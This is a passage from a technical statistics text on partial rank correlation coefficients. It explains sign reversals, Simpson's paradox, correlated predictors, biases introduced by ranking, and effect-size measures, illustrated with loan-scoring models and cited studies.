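The rank correlations follow without any simulation. For two jointly normal variables with a Pearson correlation of r, Spearman's correlation is (6/π) arcsin(r/2). The output has variance 1 + 0.25 − 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.45, which gives these values:

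| Pair | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| X and output | 0.3/√0.45 = 0.447 | 0.431 |
| Z and output | 0.6/√0.45 = 0.894 | 0.886 |
| X and Z | 0.8 | 0.786 |

The PRCC of X is (0.431 − 0.786 × 0.886) / 0.287 = −0.265 / 0.287 = −0.92, while its bivariate rank correlation is +0.43. For Z, both coefficients are positive, with a bivariate rank correlation of +0.89 and a PRCC of +0.98.

The partial effect of X is negative because, with Z held at 0, raising X from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 0 to −0.5. Few rows with X = 1 have Z near 0, however. The marginal effect compares all rows with X = 1 to all rows with X = 0, and it is positive. When X = 1, Z averages 0.8, so the average output is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, compared with 0 when X = 0.

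The marginal effect depends on the correlation between the predictors, so it can change even when the function stays the same. In the next table, the output is always Z − 0.5X and only the data rows differ.

| Correlation of X and Z | Bivariate rank correlation of X | PRCC of X |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.43 | −0.93 |
| 0.3 | −0.20 | −0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | −0.91 |
| 0.8 | +0.43 | −0.92 |

The bivariate correlation changes sign when the correlation between the predictors passes 0.5, the size of X's coefficient, while the PRCC hardly changes. An analyst who looked only at bivariate correlations could conclude that two lenders with the same formula treat X in opposite ways.

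In the first row of the table, the two measures have the same sign because the predictors are uncorrelated. By the one-control formula given earlier, adjustment cannot reverse a sign in that case.

Suppose that, in a model of any shape, X and Z are independent and raising X lowers the output at every value of Z. Rows with a high X then have the same mix of Z values as rows with a low X. Their output is lower at each of those values, so their average output must be lower too.

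An analyst can check a suspected reversal by drawing the predictors independently in a designed sample. If the marginal coefficient is positive in the lender's records but negative in the designed sample, the positive sign came from the correlations in the records. Chance correlations in the designed sample do little harm, because a correlation of 0.1 between X and a single control can reverse the sign only if the correlation between X and the output is smaller than 0.1 in absolute value.

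### Simpson's paradox

The same reversal can happen with yes/no predictors, where averages are enough to show it. Suppose a model estimates each loan applicant's chance of repayment from two predictors: income (high or low) and residence (city or country).

| | City | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Score with a high income | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Score with a low income | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Share of applicants with high incomes | 80% | 20% |
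| Average score | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The average score for city applicants is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.60, and the average for country applicants is 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.40. City applicants score 0.20 higher on average, although the model scores a city applicant 0.10 lower than a country applicant with the same income.

Cochran's formula explains the difference. A high income adds 0.50 to the score, and high incomes are 60 percentage points more common in the city. Income therefore contributes 0.50 × 0.60 = +0.30 to the gap in average scores, and living in the city contributes −0.10, for a total of +0.20. If the shares of high incomes differed by less than 20 points, the city would have the lower average score. With 100 applicants from each place, the bivariate rank correlation between living in the city and the score is +0.26, but the PRCC is −1.

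This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses in the combined data. Karl Pearson and colleagues described it in 1899, and the name comes from Edward Simpson's 1951 paper. A model that predicts which bills become law shows a similar reversal between the House and the Senate.

The usual examples come from data about people. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (Yang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of two kidney stone treatments in which one had the higher recovery rate overall but the lower rate for both small and large stones. *De-paradox Tree* (Teng and Lin, 2026) uses an American job-training programme whose participants earned less than non-participants overall, but more within both the Black and the non-Black group. Black people had lower incomes on average and were more likely to join.

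The groups don't have to be people. *Explaining the "Why"* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two data centres handle requests and the overall success rate drops within a minute.

| | 10:00 | 10:01 |
|---|---|---|
| First data centre | 40 of 50 (80%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Second data centre | 10 of 20 (50%) | 55 of 100 (55%) |
| Both | 50 of 70 (71%) | 100 of 150 (67%) |

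Both centres became more reliable, but the overall rate fell because the weaker centre's share of the requests rose from two-sevenths to two-thirds.

A numerical predictor can also be positively correlated with the outcome within every group but negatively correlated with it when the groups are pooled. *A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026) splits the pooled correlation into parts due to differences between group averages and differences within groups. In its example, the correlation within each group is +0.63, but the group averages lie on a falling line, so their correlation is −1. About three-quarters of the variance of each variable lies between groups, so the pooled correlation is roughly 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 0.63, or −0.6.

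Authors differ in how strictly they use the name. Yang and colleagues require the trend to reverse, or at least disappear, in every group. When no group shows an association but the combined data do, they call it Yule's association paradox. In the loan example, this would happen if the model ignored where people live and gave every high-income applicant 0.70 and every low-income applicant 0.20. City applicants would still average 0.60, compared with 0.30 for country applicants.

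*Linear Model and Extensions* uses the name Simpson's paradox more loosely, for any two regressions in which adding controls changes the sign of a coefficient. Knaeble and Dutter prove that the strict version, in which the trend reverses in every group, always produces a reversal in the regression, but that the regression can also reverse without it. Their example is the study of graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower admission rate overall but a higher one in most but not all departments. *Odds are the sign is right* (2023) proves a similar result for three yes/no variables, where the regression reverses exactly when the correlation condition holds. So a positive bivariate correlation and a negative PRCC do not show that the trend is negative in every group.

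Whether to call this sign change a paradox is a matter of taste. *Revisiting Simpson's Paradox* (2016) gives an example in which the correlation is 0.5 between x and y, 0.7 between y and z, and 0.8 between x and z. When y is regressed on x and z, the coefficient of x is −0.167. It is negative because the product of the last two correlations, 0.56, is slightly larger than 0.5. The paper finds "nothing paradoxical, or surprising" in this, because the correlation and the coefficient describe different distributions. This is mathematically correct, but the result surprises people because they read both numbers as "the effect of x".

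### Effects that differ between groups

In the loan example, living in the city lowers the score by 0.10 at both levels of income, so the effect has the same sign in both groups and the opposite sign in the combined data. Teng and Lin distinguish this from cases where the effect itself differs between groups. Some groups then follow the overall trend and others show the opposite trend, even if the third variable is not associated with the predictor.

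Suppose a different model gives high-income applicants 0.90 in the city and 0.80 in the country, and low-income applicants 0.20 in the city and 0.30 in the country. Living in the city now raises the score of richer applicants by 0.10 and lowers the score of poorer ones by 0.10. Suppose also that high incomes are equally common in both places. With 100 applicants from each place, the results are:

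| Share with high incomes, city and country alike | City average minus country average | PRCC of city |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | +0.04 | +0.66 |
| 30% | −0.04 | −0.66 |

Within each row of the table, the marginal and partial coefficients have the same sign, as they must when the predictors are uncorrelated. But that sign depends on how many rich applicants the sample contains, and in both rows it is wrong for one of the income groups. Adjusting for income cannot fix this because there is no single partial effect, so the analyst has to report the two groups separately.

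A coefficient near zero can also hide associations that have opposite signs at different values of the control. Justus and Vieira (2026), in *Covariate-adjusted statistical dependence representation through partial copulas*, study a generalization of partial correlation that does not assume linear relations, and prove that it is an average of the associations at each value of the control. In one of their examples, the association between X and Y is negative when the control is below 0.5 and positive when it is above, and the average is exactly zero, even though X and Y are independent only when the control equals 0.5.

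The two situations can also occur together. Teng and Lin imagine a version of the job-training study in which, within a single ethnic group, older participants benefit and younger ones do not. Adjusting for ethnicity would correct the comparison between groups, but the result would still be an average over people whom the programme affects in opposite ways.

### Which question each sign answers

A loan officer who knows only where an applicant lives should expect a score of about 0.60 for someone from the city and 0.40 for someone from the country. The marginal sign is the relevant one when predicting the score from X alone, as here. It is also the relevant one for a regulator who wants to know whether country applicants as a group receive lower scores, whatever the reason.

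An applicant who asks how the model uses the address needs the sign of the partial effect. If a clerk changes "country" to "city" on the form and leaves the income unchanged, the score falls by 0.10.

Both answers are correct, but either one alone could mislead a regulator. A regulator who sees only the partial effect would conclude that a country address raises the score, and might miss that country applicants receive much lower scores on average. One who sees only the averages might ask the lender to remove a nonexistent penalty on country addresses. The lower scores come from income, and removing the address from this model would take away the 0.10 that country applicants now gain from it.

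A similar distinction appears in the debate over Shapley values, which divide a model's prediction for one case among its predictors. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of calculating them. The observational version is based on the model's expected output when only some predictors are known, so it uses the correlations in the data. The interventional version breaks those correlations and assigns importance only to predictors that the model uses. In a model of mortality trained without body mass index, the observational version assigned importance to body mass index because it is correlated with predictors that the model used.

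Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the purpose, and they test this in two settings. In the first, they trained a model to predict default on LendingClub loans. They then changed up to ten of each hypothetical applicant's predictors to their average values, in the order of importance given by each version. Following the interventional order lowered the predicted risk of default much further, because changing a predictor that the model does not use leaves the prediction the same.

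The second test used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. Here the observational version recovered more of the 40 genes. The model was a lasso, a regression that tends to keep one of several correlated genes and drop the rest, so an accurate account of the model missed genes that affected the response. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between the two versions as controversial.

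Much of the disagreement disappears once people state their question. PRCC is usually used to answer questions about the model, and for those the bivariate correlation is a poor substitute when the predictors are correlated.

PRCC, however, adjusts for the other predictors by subtracting fitted lines, not by literally holding them fixed. *Linear Model and Extensions* warns against taking "ceteris paribus" ("other things being equal") too seriously, because algebra alone cannot hold a variable constant. An experiment may be the only way to do that with data about people, but an analyst can check the partial sign for a black-box model directly by changing one input and running the model again.

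Neither sign establishes a causal effect in the world without further assumptions. Even the effect of moving to the city on a person's own score depends on facts outside the model. Suppose city jobs pay better, and moving there raises a person's chance of a high income from 20% to 80%. The mover's expected score then rises from 0.40 to 0.60, and the marginal difference is the causal effect of the move. Suppose instead that people with high incomes choose to live in the city, and moving changes nobody's income. The move then lowers the score by 0.10, and the partial difference is the causal effect. The model and the table of applicants are identical in both cases.

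Whether moving would make someone more likely to repay is a separate question about the borrower rather than the score, and adjusting for more variables does not always help answer it. In *Finding Associations among Histone Modifications Using Sparse Partial Correlation Networks*, Lasserre, Chung and Vingron (2013) calculated partial correlations from ranked measurements of chemical marks on the proteins that package DNA. They note that adjustment usually weakens an association but can also create one. If two unrelated variables both influence a third, they become associated once the analyst adjusts for the third.

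Suppose low income and careless budgeting are unrelated but both cause missed payments. Among people with the same number of missed payments, those with higher incomes will tend to be more careless, since something other than income must explain their missed payments. An analyst who adjusts for missed payments would find that higher earners budget worse, even though income and budgeting are unrelated in the whole population.

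Teng and Lin's method therefore requires the user to exclude such common consequences from the adjustment. It also assumes that the data include every variable that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, and that people of every kind had some chance of being in either group. No table of inputs and outputs, however large, can establish the first two conditions. The user has to judge them from knowledge of how the records arose.

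## How correlated predictors bias the estimate

Published advice on using PRCC with correlated predictors conflicts. Marino and colleagues recommend it only where the inputs have little or no correlation. But *Application of Stochastic and Deterministic Techniques for Uncertainty Quantification and Sensitivity Analysis* (2019) prefers partial correlation to standardized regression coefficients when inputs are highly correlated, because partial correlation excludes the influence of the other inputs. Choosing between these two measures doesn't change the sign of the effect, because a standardized coefficient from a regression on all the inputs also adjusts for the others and always has the same sign as the partial correlation.

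Correlated inputs can cause three different problems, which Marino and colleagues do not describe. First, the other predictors may explain so much of the variation in X that chance determines the sign of the estimate; more rows help with this. Second, the regressions may remove only part of the other predictors' influence, which more rows do not fix. Third, the predictors may be linked by definition, so that nobody could change one while holding the others fixed.

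### Imprecise signs

PRCC uses only the part of X that the other predictors do not explain. Let R² be the share of the variance in X's ranks that a regression on the other predictors' ranks explains. The variance inflation factor is

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²).

The variance inflation factor (VIF) is the factor by which correlation with the other predictors multiplies the variance of X's estimated slope. In the six-row example, X and Z have a rank correlation of 0.829, so R² is 0.69 and the VIF is 3.2. The standard error of the slope is √3.2, or 1.8, times what it would be with uncorrelated predictors and the same scatter.

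On the scale of PRCC, the loss of precision looks different. The standard error given earlier depends on the number of rows and controls, not on how strongly the predictors are correlated. Instead, the coefficient itself shrinks towards zero. If the ranks have a variance of 1, b is the slope of X and σ is the standard deviation of the scatter left after regressing on all the predictors, then

PRCC = b√(1 − R²) / √[b²(1 − R²) + σ²].

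Suppose b is −0.1, σ is 0.5 and there is one other predictor, Z. The last column of the table is calculated with Fisher's transform, assuming the scatter is random.

| Rank correlation of X and Z | VIF | PRCC of X | Chance of a positive estimate from 200 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.3% |
| 0.80 | 2.8 | −0.12 | 5% |
| 0.95 | 10 | −0.06 | 19% |
| 0.99 | 50 | −0.03 | 35% |

The slope is the same in every line, but in the last one the estimate has the wrong sign in about one in three samples. Reducing that chance to 1% would take about 6,800 rows, compared with fewer than 400 at a correlation of 0.80.

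A deterministic model has no noise, so the scatter must come from curves and interactions that a linear regression on ranks cannot fit. If the output ranks were an exact linear function of the input ranks, σ would be zero and the PRCC would be −1 at any finite VIF. The six-row example comes close to this, with a PRCC of −0.95. A large VIF alone therefore does not make a sign unreliable. The amount of remaining scatter also matters, and an interval for the coefficient accounts for both.

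Brain imaging researchers face this problem in practice because they adjust for many correlated variables at once. In *Regularized partial correlation provides reliable functional connectivity estimates*, Peterson, Sanchez-Romero and colleagues (2025) compared ways of measuring the connection between two brain regions from their recorded activity. Plain correlations were stable between scanning sessions but included indirect connections through other regions. Partial correlations were closer to the truth on average but varied so much between sessions that a single estimate was often far off.

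Peterson and colleagues preferred the graphical lasso as a remedy. It estimates the inverse matrix from which partial correlations are calculated, but penalizes the sum of the absolute values of its off-diagonal entries. The penalty shrinks weakly supported entries towards zero and sets many to exactly zero. They chose its strength by testing how well the estimates predicted held-out activity. The results were much more repeatable, and they agreed better with the brain's physical connections and with the known connections in simulated networks. An analyst could apply the same penalty to a matrix of rank correlations, but this would introduce some bias towards zero. A coefficient of zero could then mean that the rows contain too little information about X, even if the model uses X.

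### Influence that the adjustment leaves behind

Let X, Z and W be standard normal, where X and Z have a correlation of 0.8 and W is uncorrelated with both. The model returns Z + W and does not use X, so a measure of X's partial effect should be zero.

By the formula for normal variables given earlier, the rank correlation is 0.786 between X and Z, 0.548 between X and the output, and 0.690 between the output and each of Z and W. Because the two controls are uncorrelated with each other, the one-control formula extends by subtracting a term for each:

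PRCC = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz − r_xw r_yw) / √[(1 − r_xz² − r_xw²)(1 − r_yz² − r_yw²)]

= (0.5477 − 0.7859 × 0.6902 − 0) / √(0.3823 × 0.0474) = 0.0052 / 0.1346 ≈ 0.039.

This is the population value, which estimates approach as the sample grows. With 1,000 rows, an estimate of 0.039 gives a t statistic of 1.2, which is not significant. With 50,000 rows, t is about 8.7, which is highly significant even though the model never uses the predictor.

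The error arises because the output is a sum of raw values, and converting them to ranks makes the relation curved. As Z moves from its 50th to its 90th percentile, the average percentile of the output rises from 50 to 77, or about 0.7 points per point of Z. Between the 90th and 99th percentiles of Z, it rises from 77 to 91, or about 1.6 points per point. The average rank of X follows a similar curve, rising by about 0.8 points per point of Z over the first range and 1.5 over the second. Straight-line fits don't capture this curvature, so both sets of residuals still contain some of Z's influence and are therefore correlated with each other.

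With the raw values, a regression on Z and W would fit the output perfectly and leave no residuals to correlate, so the error here comes from ranking, although ranking protects the coefficient in other ways. Adjusting for W also makes the error larger. Without that adjustment, the coefficient would be 0.012. W is unrelated to X, so including it leaves the numerator unchanged, but it removes most of the scatter in the output, which shrinks the denominator.

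An error of 0.039 matters little for a predictor with a coefficient of −0.9, but it can reverse the sign of a coefficient near zero. If the model returns Z + W − 0.01X, raising X always lowers the output, but the population PRCC of X is about +0.02.

Marino and colleagues obtained a similar number for a different reason. They added a dummy parameter, which appears nowhere in the equations, to their predator–prey analysis, and its PRCC was 0.041. This was not significantly different from zero, and it should shrink in larger samples. When an analyst draws all the predictors independently, the PRCC of a predictor the model ignores is zero apart from chance. An analyst cannot detect the error in the Z + W example with a dummy drawn independently of the other inputs, because that error depends on the correlation between X and Z.

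Statisticians have known about this limitation for decades. *The Ranges of Limiting Values of Some Partial Correlations under Conditional Independence* (Korn, 1984) shows that when two variables are unrelated at every value of a control, their partial correlation may not approach zero as the sample grows. This holds for partial correlations based on Pearson's coefficient, Spearman's, or Kendall's, which compares the order of pairs of rows. Korn calculated the possible limits for normal variables and for their exponentials, which are lognormal. Pearson's version approaches zero for normal variables but may not for lognormal ones. Spearman's version has the same limits in both cases, because taking exponentials leaves the ranks unchanged.

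The choice of adjustment can also change the conclusion of a real study. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, examined 703 pairs of language models. They asked whether models that construct their responses differently, as measured by file compression, are less likely to give the same wrong answers. More capable models might differ on both counts, so they adjusted for each pair's average accuracy and for the gap between the two accuracies. They entered these controls in three ways and averaged the partial rank correlations over ten benchmarks:

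| Form of the accuracy controls | Partial rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw values | −0.077 | −0.188 to +0.034 |
| Raw values, squares and product | −0.140 | −0.246 to −0.035 |
| Ranks | −0.148 | −0.245 to −0.050 |

With raw controls, the interval includes zero. Tieman and Markou found that the relation between accuracy and the ranked variables was curved. After the linear adjustment, the squares and product explained about 30% of the remaining variation in the ranked measure of shared errors. Tieman and Markou treat the agreement between the last two lines as support for using ranks, but note that ranks can fail to remove part of any influence that is additive in raw values, as in the Z + W example.

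An analyst can run a similar check on any PRCC by adding squares and products of the ranked controls and seeing whether the coefficient changes. But an unchanged coefficient does not prove that the adjustment is complete. In the Z + W example, the curve is steeper at both ends. Squares and products cannot match that shape, so the analyst would have to add cubes as well.

### Controls that act through their square

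The error can be far larger than 0.039. Justus and Vieira let Z be standard normal and set both X and Y equal to Z² plus independent noise with variance σ². Once Z is known, X carries no information about Y. But Z has no correlation with either of them, because large positive and large negative values of Z have the same effect. Linear adjustment for Z therefore changes nothing, and the partial correlation equals the ordinary one. The variance of Z² is 2, which gives

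partial correlation of X and Y = 2 / (2 + σ²).

The correlation is 0.67 when σ² is 1 and 0.995 when σ² is 0.01, and it approaches 1 as the noise disappears. If Y is the output of a model that computes Z² exactly, Y has no noise of its own, so the correlation is higher, at √[2/(2 + σ²)].

The example uses unranked data, but ranking would not help. The ranks of Z are also uncorrelated with the ranks of X and Y, by the same symmetry, so the PRCC equals the bivariate rank correlation between X and Y, which also approaches 1 as the noise shrinks.

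Suppose a lender's model gives its highest scores to middle-aged applicants and does not use working hours, which also peak in middle age. Age then has little rank correlation with either the score or working hours. Adjusting for age therefore removes almost none of the association between working hours and the score, so working hours get a large positive PRCC.

Ranking does help if the control stays on one side of the turning point. When Z takes only positive values, Z and Z² have identical ranks, so linear adjustment on the ranks removes almost all of Z's influence if the noise is small. Qian and Mahdi found a similar contrast for an input's own coefficient. A squared input with only positive values had a fairly high correlation with the output, but both the ordinary and rank correlations fell sharply when they shifted its range to straddle the turning point. Ranking also helps when the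 outcome levels off as the control grows, without turning back, as in *Directional coherence and effect magnitude in single-cell CRISPR perturbation responses*.

An analyst who suspects a turning point can add another control, such as the applicant's distance in years from middle age. This works only if the analyst guesses the right shape, which is hard to do for every predictor of a black-box model.

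### Repairing the adjustment

A more general fix is to replace the straight lines with flexible regressions, such as random forests or smooth curves, and then compare the residuals as before. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) bases a test on the covariance between the two sets of residuals. The analyst can use any regression method that is accurate enough. The mean squared error in estimating X's average given the controls, multiplied by the corresponding error for Y, must shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the number of rows. With 10,000 rows, the product should be well below 0.0001, so errors well below 0.01 in each regression would be enough. A straight line fitted to a curve fails this requirement because its error levels off above zero however many rows there are.

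Some such assumption is unavoidable with a continuous control. The control almost never takes the same value twice, so the analyst has to assume that rows with similar values behave similarly. Shah and Peters prove that a test that gives false alarms at most 5% of the time for every possible continuous distribution also detects any real association at most 5% of the time. With a yes/no control, the analyst can test within each group.

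To adapt this method to PRCC, an analyst would rank X and the output, regress both sets of ranks flexibly on the other predictors, and correlate the residuals without ranking them again. *Are your covariates under control?* uses questionnaire data to show the danger of ranking the residuals. Regressing out a covariate, such as age, and then applying a rank-based transformation to make the residuals normally distributed reintroduced a correlation with the covariate. Transforming first and regressing afterwards left no linear correlation.

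Partial rank correlation can also mislead when a deterministic model ignores X. The other predictors then determine the output completely, so a good enough regression leaves residuals near zero. The correlation divides by the size of these residuals, so small errors of fit may move it anywhere between −1 and +1. The covariance of the residuals would be near zero, correctly suggesting that X has no effect. The analyst should therefore check how much of the output's variation remains after the regression before interpreting the correlation.

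Two other repairs replace ordinary ranks with ranks among comparable rows. Suppose an applicant owes $30,000, and 80% of applicants with similar incomes owe less. The applicant's conditional rank for debt is then 0.8, regardless of their rank in the whole file. The analyst ranks the score in the same way. The joint distribution of the two conditional ranks is the partial copula, and its correlation summarizes how debt and score move together among people with similar incomes. In the example with Z², this correlation is correctly zero.

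For continuous variables, the probability-scale residuals described earlier equal twice the conditional rank minus 1, so both give the same correlation, but the residuals work better when there are ties. Liu, Shepherd and Li, in *PResiduals*, present software that calculates these residuals for any ordered variable, including ordered categories, and uses them to adjust Spearman's correlation. Bergsma (2011), however, says in *Nonparametric testing of conditional independence by means of the partial copula* that the partial copula method does not yet work for discrete variables.

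Both methods assume that the analyst can estimate the whole conditional distribution of X and of the output, not only their averages. Justus and Vieira knew these distributions in their simulations because they had generated the data. In one case with 5,000 rows, X and Y had a rank correlation of 0.795 but were unrelated once Z was known, and the partial copula gave −0.005. In another, the rank correlation was +0.386 and the partial copula gave −0.202. The second case used a normal pattern of dependence, for which the ordinary PRCC would be about −0.175, so using the partial copula changes the result little there. Justus and Vieira say that methods of estimating partial copulas from real data need further development.

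Bergsma estimated the conditional ranks by giving more weight to rows with similar values of the control. He used the method to test whether the rate at which 35 heart patients cleared the drug digoxin was related to urine flow after adjusting for kidney function. A test based on the correlation of the conditional ranks gave a p-value of 0.018, while other tests on the same ranks gave values up to 0.107. Many patients are roughly comparable when there is only one control, but with 20 predictors an applicant may have no close match in the lender's records, and the estimates then depend heavily on the assumed model.

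Deterministic outputs are a problem for this method too. Bergsma's simulations produced too many false positives when the noise was very small, which he attributes to overfitting. Suppose all the other predictors are used as controls. If the model ignores X, the output has only one possible value once the controls are known, so its conditional rank is not properly defined. If the output always increases with X, the conditional ranks of X and the output are identical and their correlation is exactly +1, even if the effect is tiny. With these controls, the partial copula can therefore show the direction of an effect but not its size.

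### Predictors that cannot vary alone

No regression method can rescue a comparison that makes no sense. Suppose a lender's records contain mortgage debt M, card debt C and total debt T = M + C, and the model returns −M − 2C. Raising mortgage debt while card debt stays fixed lowers the score by 1 per unit. Raising mortgage debt while total debt stays fixed requires an equal cut in card debt, so the score rises by 1. If M and C are independent and standard normal, the population PRCC of mortgage debt depends on the controls as follows:

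| Predictors adjusted for | PRCC of mortgage debt |
|---|---|
| Card debt | −0.93 |
| Total debt | +0.92 |
| Card debt and total debt | +0.39 |

The first two coefficients have different but sensible interpretations. One concerns extra borrowing, and the other concerns replacing card debt with a mortgage. The last has no sensible interpretation, because mortgage debt cannot change while card debt and total debt both stay fixed. With raw values, the regression of M on C and T would fit perfectly and leave no residuals to correlate. Ranking hides this problem because the rank of a sum is not a linear combination of the ranks of its parts, so the regression leaves some residuals and the program returns a number.

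Predictors that are products or ratios of other predictors cause the same problem. Many lending models use debt, income and the ratio of debt to income, and a person's debt cannot change while income and the ratio both stay fixed. Drawing every column of a designed sample independently does not solve this. The sample might pair a debt of $20,000 and an income of $50,000 with a ratio of 3, and the model would still score this impossible applicant. The analyst should instead draw debt and income and calculate the ratio from them.

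The analyst can likewise treat the connected columns as a group in the explanation. In the debt example, the analyst could report one coefficient for total debt, which has a rank correlation of −0.94 with the score. The analyst has to decide which columns belong together and assume that a single number can represent them. If mortgage debt raised the score and card debt lowered it, the sign for total debt would depend on which varied more among the applicants. When no sensible total exists, a method that divides the output's variance can still assign a share to the whole group, as Marino and colleagues note, but the share has no sign. PRCC offers no way to divide the variance that correlated inputs explain jointly, as *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) points out.

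Grouping can also help with predictors that are merely very similar, such as income and spending. If their ranks have a correlation of 0.99, the variance of each slope is 50 times what it would be without the correlation, but the sum of the two slopes has about the same variance as the slope of a single uncorrelated predictor. The records may therefore show clearly that the score rises when income and spending rise together, even if they cannot show which is responsible.

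## What the size of the coefficient measures, and which effects it misses

Even when the predictors are independent and every sign is right, a large PRCC does not necessarily mean that a predictor accounts for much of the output's variance. Let the output be X₁ + 0.1X₂, where X₁ and X₂ are independent standard normal variables. The output's variance is 1 + 0.01 = 1.01, and X₂ contributes about 1% of it. Yet the PRCC of X₂ is 0.91, compared with 0.999 for X₁.

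### A large coefficient for a small effect

By the formula for normal variables, the rank correlation with the output is 0.99453 for X₁ and 0.09506 for X₂. The predictors are uncorrelated, so the one-control formula reduces to

PRCC of X₂ = 0.09506 / √(1 − 0.99453²) = 0.09506 / 0.1044 = 0.91.

The denominator is small because X₁ explains 98.9% of the variance in the ranked output. X₂ explains about 83% of the remaining 1.1%, so its partial rank correlation is the square root of 0.83, or about 0.91. With raw values, X₂ would explain all of the remainder and its partial correlation would be exactly 1.

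Shrinking the effect hardly changes the coefficient. If the output is X₁ + 0.01X₂, then X₂ supplies only 0.01% of the variance, but its PRCC is still 0.91, because the remainder shrinks along with the effect. (The sample must have enough rows for such a small effect to change their order.)

This happens because the model is deterministic. Suppose a recorded outcome equals X₁ + 0.1X₂ plus independent noise with a variance of 1. The PRCC of X₂ with the outcome is then 0.09, because adjusting for X₁ doesn't remove the noise. A PRCC of 0.91 with a model's output may reflect a trivial effect, though a reader used to partial correlations from surveys or medical data would call it enormous.

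Helton and Davis found the same problem in a sum of three independent inputs that account for about 89%, 10% and 1% of the variance. Each input has a partial correlation of 1 with the sum, so the coefficients give "no information on the importance of individual variables". They say the same of PRCCs, but this is only roughly true after ranking. For uniform inputs like theirs, the population PRCCs are about 0.997, 0.98 and 0.82.

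*Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* rejects the partial correlation as a sensitivity index on the grounds that it measures how linear the relation between an input and the output is, not how important the input is. Similarly, PRCC measures how closely the ranked output follows a straight line in the ranked predictor once the other predictors are accounted for.

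### Measures scaled to the whole output

Two related coefficients avoid this inflation. The standardized rank regression coefficient (SRRC) is the slope of a predictor in a regression of the ranked output on all the ranked predictors, with every column measured in standard deviations. The semi-partial rank correlation adjusts the ranked predictor for the others, as PRCC does, but correlates the residuals with the unadjusted ranked output. With one control, all three have the same numerator, c = r_xy − r_xz r_yz:

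SRRC = c / (1 − r_xz²)

semi-partial = c / √(1 − r_xz²)

PRCC = c / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)]

They therefore always agree in sign. As *Relations between networks, regression, partial correlation, and latent variable model* (2020) explains for unranked data, only the partial correlation also divides by the variation left in the output. The table compares them for the sum above and for the earlier example, Z − 0.5X, where the correlation between X and Z is 0.8.

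| Output | Predictor | SRRC | Semi-partial | PRCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ + 0.1X₂ | X₁ | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| X₁ + 0.1X₂ | X₂ | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.91 |
| Z − 0.5X | Z | 1.43 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Z − 0.5X | X | −0.69 | −0.43 | −0.92 |

The standardized regression coefficient and the partial correlation can differ even after all variables have been standardized, although Qian and Mahdi write that they are then equivalent. For the first function, standardizing leaves the raw partial correlation of X₂ at 1 and its regression coefficient at 0.1.

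An SRRC can exceed 1, as it does for Z, because it describes a change in Z with X fixed, and Z rarely varies that much on its own. The square of a semi-partial correlation is easier to interpret. It is the increase in the share of variance explained from adding the predictor to a regression that already contains the others. For X, it is 0.43², so adding X raises the explained share by about 18 percentage points.

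PRCC always puts the predictors in the same order as the semi-partial correlation. If s is the semi-partial correlation and R² is the share of variance that the full regression on ranks explains, then

PRCC = s / √(s² + 1 − R²).

Since R² is the same for every predictor in the model, a larger s always means a larger PRCC, but PRCCs do not preserve the proportions between values of s. In Qian and Mahdi's function, X₁² + X₂X₃ + X₄, the PRCCs of X₁ and X₂ are 0.91 and 0.73, although X₁ alone accounts for about 40% of the output's variance and X₂ alone for 9%.

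People often read PRCC charts as rankings of influence. *Stoichiometric ontogenetic development influences population dynamics* (2025), for example, reports PRCCs for a model of algae and the animals that graze on them, and describes the values of greatest magnitude as the most influential. This is a reasonable way to order the parameters if their effects are monotonic. But a bar twice as long doesn't mean twice the influence, and a parameter with a long bar may still have little effect on the model's output.

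Semi-partial correlations have their own weakness. When predictors carry nearly the same information, they all get small values. Suppose the output is X₁ + X₂, and X₁ and X₂ have a correlation of 0.99. With raw values, each predictor's semi-partial correlation is 0.07, so each explains only 0.5% of the output's variance beyond what the other explains, although together they determine the output completely.

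Zuber and Strimmer (2011), in *High-Dimensional Regression and Variable Selection Using CAR Scores*, want a measure of importance that divides R² among the predictors and equals the squared plain correlation when the predictors are uncorrelated. They reject the partial correlation because it fails the second condition, as X₁ + 0.1X₂ illustrates. Their alternative, the CAR score, transforms the predictors into uncorrelated versions that stay close to the originals, then correlates each version with the output.

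In 1980, Lindeman and colleagues proposed another approach, which adds the predictors to the regression in every possible order and averages the increase in R² that each brings. *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (2026) points out that these averages are Shapley values.

Lindeman's method and CAR scores can divide the variance of the same linear formula differently. For Z − 0.5X, using raw values, Lindeman's method assigns 20% of the variance to X and 80% to Z. The CAR score of X is zero, so all the variance goes to Z, even though the model uses X. When predictors are correlated, they share part of the variance, and any division of that part depends on a convention. The negative sign of X's coefficient does not depend on that convention, which is a good reason to use PRCC for direction and report size separately.

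### The same coefficient in any units

PRCC stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the model's output, such as converting a classifier's probabilities to log-odds. A decreasing transformation, such as replacing the chance of repayment with the chance of default, reverses the sign of every coefficient.

A drawback of PRCC is that it has no units. Suppose one lender's model returns chances of repayment p from 0.10 to 0.90, and another lender's model returns 0.65 + 0.001p for the same applicants. The second model's scores all lie within a tenth of a percentage point of each other, yet debt has the same PRCC, SRRC and semi-partial rank correlation in both models. To show how much debt matters in practice, the analyst has to return to the original output and report, for example, the average change in the estimated chance of repayment when each applicant's debt rises by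 $10,000.

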